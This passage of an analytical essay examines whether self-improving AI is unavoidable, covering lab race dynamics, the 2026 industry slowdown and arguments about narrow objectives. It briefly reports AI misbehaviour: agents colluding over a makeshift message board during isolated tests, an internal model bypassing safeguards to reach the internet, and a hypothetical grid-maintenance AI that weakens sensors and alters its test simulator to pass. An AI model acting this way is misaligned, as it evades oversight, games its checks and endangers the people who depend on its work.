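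The other two meanings also differ. A forecast based on present incentives has to include the laws, safety work and public pressure that already exist, while step 5 is about what would happen without any special effort. Christiano's 50% estimate is also about what would happen without such effort, and he can give it without expecting developers to take the fastest and easiest route.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the first meaning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. His objection is sound, but it doesn't follow that the risks can be made very small, because a risk can depend on our choices and still be large under the best choice available. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains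 that Amodei gives no reasons for his assertion that AI can be built safely.

### The completion conjecture and the race

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture comes closest to implying that powerful AI is unavoidable. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Many people are looking for useful inventions, and their discoveries accumulate, so one group's decision not to pursue a technology only delays its arrival.

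Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply when a capability will arrive or that anyone will use it. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, and nobody has tested one as large since. The conjecture also doesn't determine the order in which inventions arrive, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this order can decide whether an invention is a disaster. His example in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) is an effective missile shield, which makes a great difference if it arrives before long-range nuclear missiles are widespread. Similarly, superintelligence might be inevitable in the long run and still be safe if reliable methods of control came first. But Nielsen thinks some discoveries may be so hard to defend against, in any order, that the only protection is not to make them.

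The stronger argument that this outcome is the default concerns the next few years and rests on competition. A company that automates AI research gains an advantage over rivals that haven't. Governments have a similar reason to hurry. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or take action before that happened. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

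The leading laboratories don't have much time to spare. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile report on Amodei's proposals, says he wrote that the top American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A laboratory with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks.

### Two laboratories in a trap

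A multipolar trap is a contest in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to slow down for safety or race ahead. In this made-up example, the first number in each cell is what laboratory A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

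If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, for a total of 4, the lowest in the table. This happens even if neither is reckless or badly informed, and a sincere appeal to be careful has no effect unless it changes the payoffs.

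A penalty can change the incentive to race. Suppose a regulator fines a laboratory 5 points if it is caught racing. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only half a point, and racing is still worthwhile. With a 50% chance, the expected fine is 2.5 points, which is more than a laboratory can gain by racing, so both laboratories do better to slow down. The chance of getting caught has to exceed 40% for the fine to have this effect. Better inspection can therefore replace a larger fine, which is useful if governments are reluctant to ruin a successful company.

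Verification can also help without any fine if the laboratories face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races in every later round. Cheating brings 8 points once and 2 points in every later round, instead of 6 in every round. Slowing down is then better if the chance of another round is above one in three after each round. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that chance has to be above 58%, so quick detection makes an agreement much easier to keep.

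An intelligence explosion would weaken this kind of agreement. A laboratory that expected to gain a permanent lead in one round would have little reason to care what its rival did in the next. Step 5 therefore depends partly on step 2, because a laboratory could gain more by cheating once if AI could improve itself faster.

The table also gives 8 points for racing alone, but this may be worth only 5 if the winner's AI might escape its control. Each laboratory then prefers to slow down if the other does, because 6 is more than 5, but still prefers to race if the other races. Neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement that it trusts the other to keep, so verification alone could be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether the race is a trap is about how many points racing alone is worth. People who think that losing control is unlikely believe winning is worth cheating for, while those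 who think it likely believe nobody should want to win.

An agreement is harder to keep when more laboratories are part of it. If each of five laboratories independently had a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five would keep it would be 59%.

Competition can also spread good practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and says that other companies then become much more interested in it. In the table's terms, skilled recruits reward careful laboratories. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low and that its success also encourages everyone else to hurry towards superintelligence. Amodei admits this tension, since a company improves others' practices most when it leads, but leading speeds up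 the whole field.

### Technologies that people held back

If competition always defeated restraint, we would expect hardly any useful technology to be left undeveloped. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, collected apparent exceptions in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), though some are much better evidence than others.

| Technology | What held it back | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
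| Human cloning | Laws and scientific norms in many countries | No |
| Experiments that combine DNA from different species | Biologists paused some of them in 1974 and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | Yes: most of the work soon resumed |
| Vaccines against group A streptococcus | US regulators restricted human trials for decades | Yes: low expected profits also discouraged developers |
| Nuclear power | Regulation and public opposition | Yes: high costs also held it back, and some countries kept building |
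| Biological weapons | A treaty of 1972 | Yes: the Soviet Union secretly broke it, and Grace allows that such weapons may not be very useful |
| Altering the climate on purpose | Opposition to outdoor experiments | Yes: no government has wanted it badly enough to test the restraint |

Restraint on human reproductive technology has held even though no single authority enforces it worldwide. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment showed that the restraint was imperfect, but it didn't set off a race among other scientists to do the same.

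But none of these technologies promised as much money or military power as AI does. A country that banned cloning gave up little, whereas AI companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. The examples show that people sometimes hold back a technology they could build, but are much weaker evidence that people could hold back one that every major power wants.

Restraint is easier with AI in one respect, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of these data centres and ways to pause particular research workloads. But this advantage may not last. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, then after five years the same result will need less than half a percent of the computing power it needs today, and inspectors will have far more places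 to search. Controls on chips would give people more time, but how much that helped would depend on how they used it.

### Choosing a different direction

People can also steer a technology without stopping it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the direction of technical change depends on who has the power to choose it and what they want. They offer renewable energy as a model. Governments paid for research and created a market, and companies learned by building the technology. The cost of solar electricity fell by more than 80% during the 2010s.

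This is good evidence that policy can make a better option cheap, but it didn't make people give up the worse one, coal, which the world burned in record amounts in 2024. Similarly, public money for AI that helps nurses or teachers wouldn't by itself stop anyone from building AI that replaces researchers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, another economist, makes a related contrast in *The Turing Trap* (2022) between AI that replaces workers by doing what they already do and AI that helps them do things they couldn't do before. He asks us to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every task of the time. People would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then came from new kinds of work. The trap is that workers replaced by machines lose bargaining power, and with it the means to change the arrangement.

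He thinks businesses, engineers and governments all favour replacing workers more than they should. Tax is one reason. Acemoglu and his colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% in the 2010s, but software and equipment at around 5% late in the decade. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine, even if the machine was no more productive. A government could remove that incentive without banning anything, which supports the view that present incentives are partly a choice.

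Others reply that assistance may only be a stage on the way to replacement. For some years after computers began to beat the best chess players, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Then the programs improved so much that the person had little to add. If AI keeps improving at a job, an employer who bought it to assist a worker may find that it can do the job without the worker. Brynjolfsson's distinction is most useful where people have a lasting advantage, or where customers insist on a person or the law requires one.

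Researchers could also change what they aim for. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that people don't agree on what artificial general intelligence means, so a field that pursues it has no clear test of success and can hide disputes about values behind a technical term. It also argues that relying on generality lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. It favors many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

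Companies pursue generality partly because the idea is fashionable, but they also have a commercial reason. One large model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developing it once can be cheaper than building a separate system for each job. That reason would remain even if researchers abandoned the term. The paper's proposal would have more effect if the governments and foundations that fund research adopted it, since they don't need to sell a product.

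### Automated research without one self-directed agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could take over AI research and improve very rapidly without any single agent that tries to improve itself, although the usual picture of an intelligence explosion includes one. Research consists of many fairly narrow tasks, and different tools could automate them one by one. The result would be a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones.

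Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a superhuman translator. It might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only turn text in one language into text in another, so it wouldn't need plans for the world. Where people did need an agent, for instance to drive a car, they could give it a limited task. For important decisions, they would ask for several options and choose between them. He points out that generals and ministers don't want to give up their power, so they would have little reason to buy a system that guessed what they wanted and acted on it.

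If Drexler is right, steps 1 and 2 could be true without leading to step 4. He also argues that human oversight needn't slow basic research much, because people can monitor the research from outside the central loop and focus on what the systems do in the world. This would reduce the pressure to choose between speed and safety.

An audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with competence at everything would be more useful than separate services. Drexler replied that it makes no sense to train one system to do everything, because nobody could say what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Later events count against this reply. Models trained on one simple objective, predicting the next fragment of text, learn a good deal about both chemistry and Greek, and companies now sell general models as agents.

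Limited tasks also gave less protection in 2026 than Drexler's proposal suggests. In Chan and colleagues' account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate tests to complete in isolation, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board. Drexler had argued that developers could easily prevent collusion between AI systems that only answer questions. These agents had far more freedom than that, so the incident doesn't refute him, but it does show that a company can divide work into small tasks among AI systems and still fail to isolate them.

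Drexler accepts that AI services would bring serious risks, including addictive products, more power for people who mean harm, and an easier route to building dangerous agents. Nielsen goes further and says that the main issue is how much power a system gives its user or itself. An obedient superintelligence controlled by a doomsday cult could be as destructive as a disobedient one. Drexler's alternative is therefore a good reply to the claim that progress requires a self-directed machine, but it only partly answers the concern that progress is dangerous.

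### The slowdown of 2026

In 2026, several laboratories began to slow down although no law required it. OpenAI, for example, announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Soon afterwards, on 19 August, the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading companies to racing drivers who slow down behind a safety car after an accident. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement, whereas a rule binds all the drivers.

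Employees of AI companies had also called for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as an employee. He also proposes that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

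Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk also expressed support. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause came after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

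These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition leaves a laboratory no choice, but weaker evidence that the race is ending. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the shelved model. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Scripps News points out that Amodei published his September essay while METR was measuring the acceleration at Anthropic.

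#### What the companies offered in November

On 30 November, both companies went further. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* puts the delay at at least six weeks and quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused it. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It continued smaller-scale research, however, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

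Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. In Ord's terms, a waiting period would put a minimum length on each generation of AI. It is one of the few proposals aimed directly at the feedback loop in step 2.

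The length of the wait matters a great deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which at least overlaps with the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. Even this estimate is generous, because a laboratory could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

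In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

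That complaint describes the trap in the payoff table, but OpenAI's plan does little to escape it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan names nobody to verify compliance and sets no consequence for a laboratory that breaks the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Amodei's plan includes both verification and consequences. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, embedded evaluators would watch every leading company, and regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

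Verification has already proved harder than it sounds. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to admit evaluators, but finds that neither has given them the full access an employee has, because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

#### Opposition from both sides

President Trump reacted sceptically to the calls for a slowdown and promised not to hold the technology back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the White House accord that six of them signed in September is voluntary. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagrees with Amodei and Altman. UA.News observes that his company earns its money from building AI infrastructure and could expect fewer orders if laboratories trained fewer models. This gives Nvidia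 an incentive to favour the race, though it doesn't make Huang wrong.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. A court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be legal. The concern is substantive because each new model costs more than the last. A joint slowdown could save the laboratories a lot of money, and customers would have reason to ask whether safety was the real motive. OpenAI itself says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

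Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down, and that large companies would end up writing the rules to keep out small ones. Chan and colleagues, who favour tools for pacing AI research, also acknowledge that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins.

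In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that Amodei asks for far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as he could without losing.

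If Lifland is right about how many years the safety work needs, his arithmetic is hard to dispute. If one year would be enough, a domestic law might provide most of that time. Nobody can currently show how long the work would take, so the choice between these plans rests largely on judgement. By the end of November, the companies had shown that they could delay a model by several weeks even when this somewhat disadvantaged them, but not that they would do so for a year or that their rivals would wait for them.

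### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that everyone will race can help to start a race. In the version of the payoff table where racing alone is worth 5, a laboratory does better to slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too, and to race if it thinks the chance is lower. If both laboratories believe a confident forecast that the other will race, both race and the forecast comes true, although each would have preferred that both slow down. In the original table the forecast makes no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

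Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, was an earlier forecast of this kind. Chipmakers used it to schedule their own work. Each company assumed that its suppliers and rivals would keep to the schedule, so each had to try. But this shared expectation could not have kept the doubling going if physics and engineering had not allowed it.

The atomic bomb shows that a forecast can help start a project but may have little influence on whether it continues. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb, and fear of a German bomb helped to bring about the American one. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near success, but the Americans carried on for other reasons.

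Nielsen also points out that a strong enough argument that AI will cause a catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it. If they succeeded, the warning would look mistaken, so past false alarms are a poor guide to how seriously to take the next one.

Whether a warning encourages people to race or to hold back probably depends on which kind of default it describes. People who hear that uncontrollable AI is unavoidable have little reason to slow down and may decide to get there first, while people who hear that it will come unless governments inspect laboratories can ask for those inspections. On safety, Amodei's two essays give the second kind of warning. But he also tells his readers that a pause is infeasible, which gives people who believe him at Google or at a laboratory in Beijing one less reason to offer to pause.

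## The case that self-improving AI is too narrow a goal

Even if laboratories slowed down, governments inspected them, and every AI system accepted correction, somebody would still have to decide what the systems are for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation of more than three hours, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) argue that the usual goals are too narrow, and that more capable AI would do more damage by pursuing them. They spoke about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their remarks about particular systems are now dated, but the argument hardly depends on them.

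### Narrow and wide boundaries

A narrow-boundary goal covers few beings, few measures and a short time, while a wide-boundary goal is meant to cover effects on everyone and everything, including indirect and distant ones. Schmachtenberger gives the example of an agency that fights world hunger, whose budget and leaders' jobs depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they can also damage topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the ocean.

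| | Narrow version of the goal | Wide version of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People who are hungry now | Also later generations, people downstream and other species |
| Measures | Number of people fed | Also soil, water, insects and whatever else the farming changes |
| Time | Until the next budget | As long as the effects last |

This can happen even if nobody at the agency is selfish, because an official who protected the soil but fed fewer people would get a smaller budget the next year. Schmachtenberger therefore blames the way institutions divide up and measure the work.

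The rows of the table overlap. An agency judged on how many people it feeds over fifty years would have good reason to look after the soil, because crops need it, even if the agency cared only about feeding people. It would have much less reason to protect fish that nobody eats. A longer time horizon corrects some omissions without an added measure, but only where the goal eventually depends on what it left out.

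Schmachtenberger accepts that a narrow goal isn't necessarily a bad one. A surgeon in the middle of an operation, for example, should focus on the patient. But he argues that people have become much better at achieving goals without becoming equally good at choosing them, and he attributes every problem that humans cause to this gap. That is too sweeping, because some problems arise when people lack the ability to achieve a good goal, as when a bridge collapses because its engineers were incompetent.

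### The argument in five steps

The conversation wanders a good deal, but its main argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. Companies and states build AI to serve their own narrow goals.
3. The better a system is at achieving a goal, the more harm it can do to whatever the goal leaves out.
4. No finite list of measures captures everything that matters.
5. Therefore something other than intelligence has to choose the goals and limit how far anyone pursues them. Schmachtenberger and Hagens call it wisdom.

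Schmachtenberger knows that people define intelligence in many ways, but he defines it as the ability to achieve goals because this ability wins contests and is what developers try to build. Part of his argument depends on this definition, which assumes that choosing good goals is a separate skill. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes good judgement would describe the problem differently, but would still have to explain how an AI system would acquire that judgement.

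The claim about companies and states is roughly right about incentives but less accurate about law. Schmachtenberger says that a public corporation has to maximise profit, and describes OpenAI as a public company wholly owned by Microsoft. Microsoft was a large investor in OpenAI, which had not sold shares to the public. Directors of American companies also have a lot of freedom to consider other interests, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires them to consider more than profit. They still have to earn or raise enormous sums to train their next models, so the pressure he describes remains. But a narrow motive doesn't always produce an equally narrow product, because a company can pursue profit by selling a model trained to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

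He supports the claim about harm by arguing that achieving a goal is easier than avoiding harm to anything else. The hunger agency needs to know how fertiliser affects crops in order to feed more people. Avoiding harm also requires knowledge of rivers, insects, food prices and the politics of farming, and the agency may not know which of these to study. He therefore expects AI to solve more of the easier problems first.

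AI could help with the harder problem too, such as by modelling what a pesticide would do to a river. Schmachtenberger agrees that people could use it this way, but thinks companies that focus on opportunities will reach the market before companies that study the risks. He also points out that AI can be combined with almost any other technology. A system that predicts how proteins fold could help cure cancer, but it could also help someone design a biological weapon. He therefore regards AI mainly as something that speeds up other dangers, though he also sees a danger that an AI might pursue its own goals.

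He illustrates the claim about measures with national income. War and addiction can raise it, so we might add measures of inequality and carbon emissions. A powerful optimiser could then improve all three numbers while damaging something else. Using ten or a hundred measures would leave the same problem, because people don't know in advance everything they will care about.

Recursive self-improvement fits this argument unusually well because more capable AI is mainly a means. Schmachtenberger compares it to money, which people pursue because it helps with almost any goal, and he connects both to instrumental convergence. A laboratory can spend years making each model better at building the next without ever deciding what the final model should do. That model could serve wide goals or narrow ones, but the process of self-improvement doesn't itself widen the goals of whoever owns the model.

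### Markets and the third attractor

Hagens calls the world economy a "superorganism". People organise themselves around profit, and together they consume ever more energy and materials, although nobody planned this. Schmachtenberger suggests that the economy "is already a general autonomous superintelligence". Prices reward some people for discovering new ways to make money and others for exploiting those discoveries as fully as possible. Billions of people, using all their computers, therefore search for ways to achieve a huge collection of narrow goals and act on what they find. He later admits that he and Hagens haven't finished discussing the question.

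The comparison has some force. Markets allocate copper between phones and power cables, although no single person knows enough to do this well. They also show that a process can damage what it doesn't account for without being hostile or even having a mind. But an economy has no single goal, and the people in it can object to what it does by striking, refusing to buy a product, or voting for a law against it. An economy run mostly by AI systems would lose many of these checks, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment.

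Schmachtenberger sees two likely bad futures. In one, rival companies and states stay in a multipolar trap, and their increasingly powerful technologies cause a catastrophe. In the other, a central authority, perhaps run by AI, prevents such catastrophes but has no checks on its own power. He calls the alternative a "third attractor", after the mathematical term for a condition that a system tends to settle into. This would be a new way for people to make decisions together that could coordinate the whole world against catastrophe while keeping checks and balances. AI would support these decisions the way printing supported democracy.

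He gives few details beyond voting from home, digital identity, and cryptographic proof of where information came from, which are hardly enough to govern the world. His account of history also raises a problem for the idea. He argues that cultures which refused the plough, because they wouldn't beat an animal all day, produced less food and lost to cultures that used it. If groups with narrow goals usually win, a wise arrangement won't attract anyone by itself. Somebody has to stop defectors, and an authority strong enough to do that everywhere looks a lot like the centralised future he wants to avoid.

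The way out would have to be enforcement that doesn't depend on a single enforcer. The Montreal agreement on CFCs is a modest example. Schmachtenberger would reply that solving problems one by one gains very little time, because the same narrow pursuit of goals keeps producing new problems. But that agreement has lasted for decades, and that much time would be extremely useful to anyone trying to design better institutions.

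### What an incomplete objective does

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical counterpart to the claim that a stronger optimiser does more harm to whatever its goal omits. In its model, a person values several things, all of which draw on limited resources, and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these things, and the robot maximises that objective.

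If the robot settles into a final state, everything its objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could take a little more from something omitted and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose we divide a budget of 100 between *x* and *y*, and the result is worth √*x* + √*y*. The robot's objective includes only *x*.

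| *x* | *y* | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the robot starts with 20 units in *x*, it does good until it reaches an even split and harm after that. The last unit it moves adds 0.05 to the value of *x* and removes 1 from the value of *y*. Anyone who judged the objective by its early results would think it was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system that values advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of a community. The total value eventually falls below where it started, whichever two of these the objective includes.

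In the table the value never falls below 10, which is disappointing but not disastrous. To prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger assumptions. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall very low.

For example, let *x* and *y* be the changes in two things from today's levels, let their sum never exceed 0, and let the value be 2 − e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), which is 0 today. A robot that maximises *x* drives *y* to its minimum. If that minimum is −1, the value ends at about −1.1. With a minimum of −5 it ends at about −146, and with −10 at about −22,000. The objective is equally incomplete in all three cases, but the loss is greater the further *y* can fall.

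#### How much a longer list helps

Suppose a budget of 100 covers ten things instead of two, and we again add up the square roots of the amounts. An even split is worth 31.6. If the objective leaves out one of the ten, the result is worth 30, only 5% less. A long list that omits one thing is then nearly as good as a complete one, even though the omitted thing gets nothing.

If we multiply the ten amounts instead, leaving one out makes the total zero. Schmachtenberger's remarks about food illustrate this second kind of value. No amount of calcium supplies any magnesium, and he argues that someone who gets plenty of calories but few nutrients can overeat and still be malnourished. His claim that no finite list is enough therefore matters most when the missing item is essential and nothing else can replace it. A stable climate may be such an item, but many things that people value are not.

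Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that having more of one thing always leaves fewer resources for the others. Topsoil doesn't fit this assumption well, because good soil makes it easier to grow food. Their result applies better to the fish in the dead zone, which use nothing the hunger agency wants but suffer from what it does. Even there, the agency would harm the fish only if keeping the water clean took resources it could use to reduce hunger.

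#### Two remedies, and the problem of speed

One remedy is to have the robot change nothing that its objective omits, so that any gain on the listed items is a real gain. But the robot would need to know what it was affecting, including things nobody had thought to mention, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is very hard.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. In the first table, someone could tell the robot to increase *x* while *x* is scarce, check the result after every 10 units, and stop it at 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a version of this reliably improves the outcome if the robot doesn't waste resources, people pick what currently matters most, and the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. If the robot moved 80 units between checks, it would go from 20 to 100 before anyone could stop it at 50.

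This condition connects the result to an intelligence explosion. People often manage with incomplete objectives because they notice the damage and revise the objectives. AI that improved itself rapidly could leave them less time to do this. So the mathematics supports Schmachtenberger's worry about powerful optimisation, but it also suggests that he is too quick to treat the incomplete list as the main problem, since an incomplete list may be good enough if people can revise it in time.

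### How much information a safe objective needs

A newer result applies more directly to very capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score an agent only on the outcome of its actions. Their example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of power cuts and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the AI makes the sensors less strict and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of power cuts but raises the risk of a huge blackout.

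An AI that acted at random would probably do little harm here, because it couldn't even write code that the operator would accept. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from competence. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective must contain at least

(1/*p*) × *D* bits of information

about what people want. Here *p* is the best average chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, and *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The first factor arises because people can't just describe one good outcome, which may turn out to be impossible. They need a long list of alternatives.

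The bound can be small. Suppose *p* is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal would score 0.01 after an allowance for variation. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because describing a single safe outcome for their software agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They could be right, but that depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the proof doesn't establish.

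The basic proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes from knowing whether one is good. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would often stay just as large. But the agent still can't generalise from one group to another, which people do constantly and models trained on human writing can do to some extent. Marklund and colleagues also assume that people fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. They leave open what happens when people keep updating it, and note that many deployed systems don't explicitly maximise an outcome.

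Marklund and colleagues give a further, more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a crude objective can do better than leaving things alone, as long as the agent pursues it only up to a point. Similarly, Schmachtenberger draws on religious and legal traditions to advise limiting how hard anyone pursues a goal that nobody can state perfectly.

### Whether wisdom can guide anyone

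Schmachtenberger defines wisdom as the difference between what we would do if we followed a weighted set of measures and what we should do. This is accurate but not much help, because to apply it we would already have to know what we should do. Two engineers might both think carefully about a valley, its people and its wildlife, and one might decide to build a dam there while the other decides not to. Each can claim to have considered the whole situation, and we can't use the definition to decide which of them is wise.

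Schmachtenberger also draws on the physicist David Bohm, who traced human problems to a habit of seeing the world in parts. On this view, people who perceived wholeness directly would choose better goals. They might, but a group sure of its own insight can be dangerous. Schmachtenberger tries to guard against this by adding that wise people know they will never consider everything properly.

Restraint is much more definite, and his best example of it is the Sabbath. If one shopkeeper works seven days a week, others have to do the same or fall behind, and eventually nobody has time for family, rest or thinking about what the work is for. A compulsory day off prevents this. People can easily check whether a shop is open without first agreeing on a measure of the good life. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is the same kind of rule, although so far the company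 has imposed it only on itself.

Restraint can also be a mistake. If people had refused every medicine with uncertain long-term effects, they would have had no antibiotics. Schmachtenberger responds by asking people to balance tradition and progress, and to learn why a rule exists before they remove it. A regulator following this advice can ask who is affected, look for effects that nobody is measuring, and prefer reversible steps. But the regulator still won't know how many benefits to give up for caution, which is usually what people disagree about.

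### The thriving of all life

Schmachtenberger thinks "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" would be a wide enough goal, and he says that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence aligned with it must have that goal themselves. He thinks companies and competing states don't have it, and therefore can't safely build increasingly general AI.

Few people would say they oppose the thriving of all life, but what helps some living things often harms others. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and some researchers hope to prevent it by wiping out the mosquitoes that carry it. Anyone who values all life needs some way to weigh those people against the mosquitoes. Someone who cares about each animal's suffering might want fewer predators, while someone who cares about ecosystems might want more. The goal also applies "in perpetuity", so a tiny effect on the very distant future could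 outweigh almost anything that happens to people now.

These disagreements are about values, so better information might not end them. A group with this goal could still impose its own version on everyone else. Schmachtenberger might reply that he is describing an attitude for the builders, and he explicitly doesn't want an AI to optimise for it. In that case, people would still need a fair political process to decide about the mosquitoes, and the decision might be better if several groups with narrower concerns, such as doctors and ecologists, each had some power to object.

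### Prices, laws and liability

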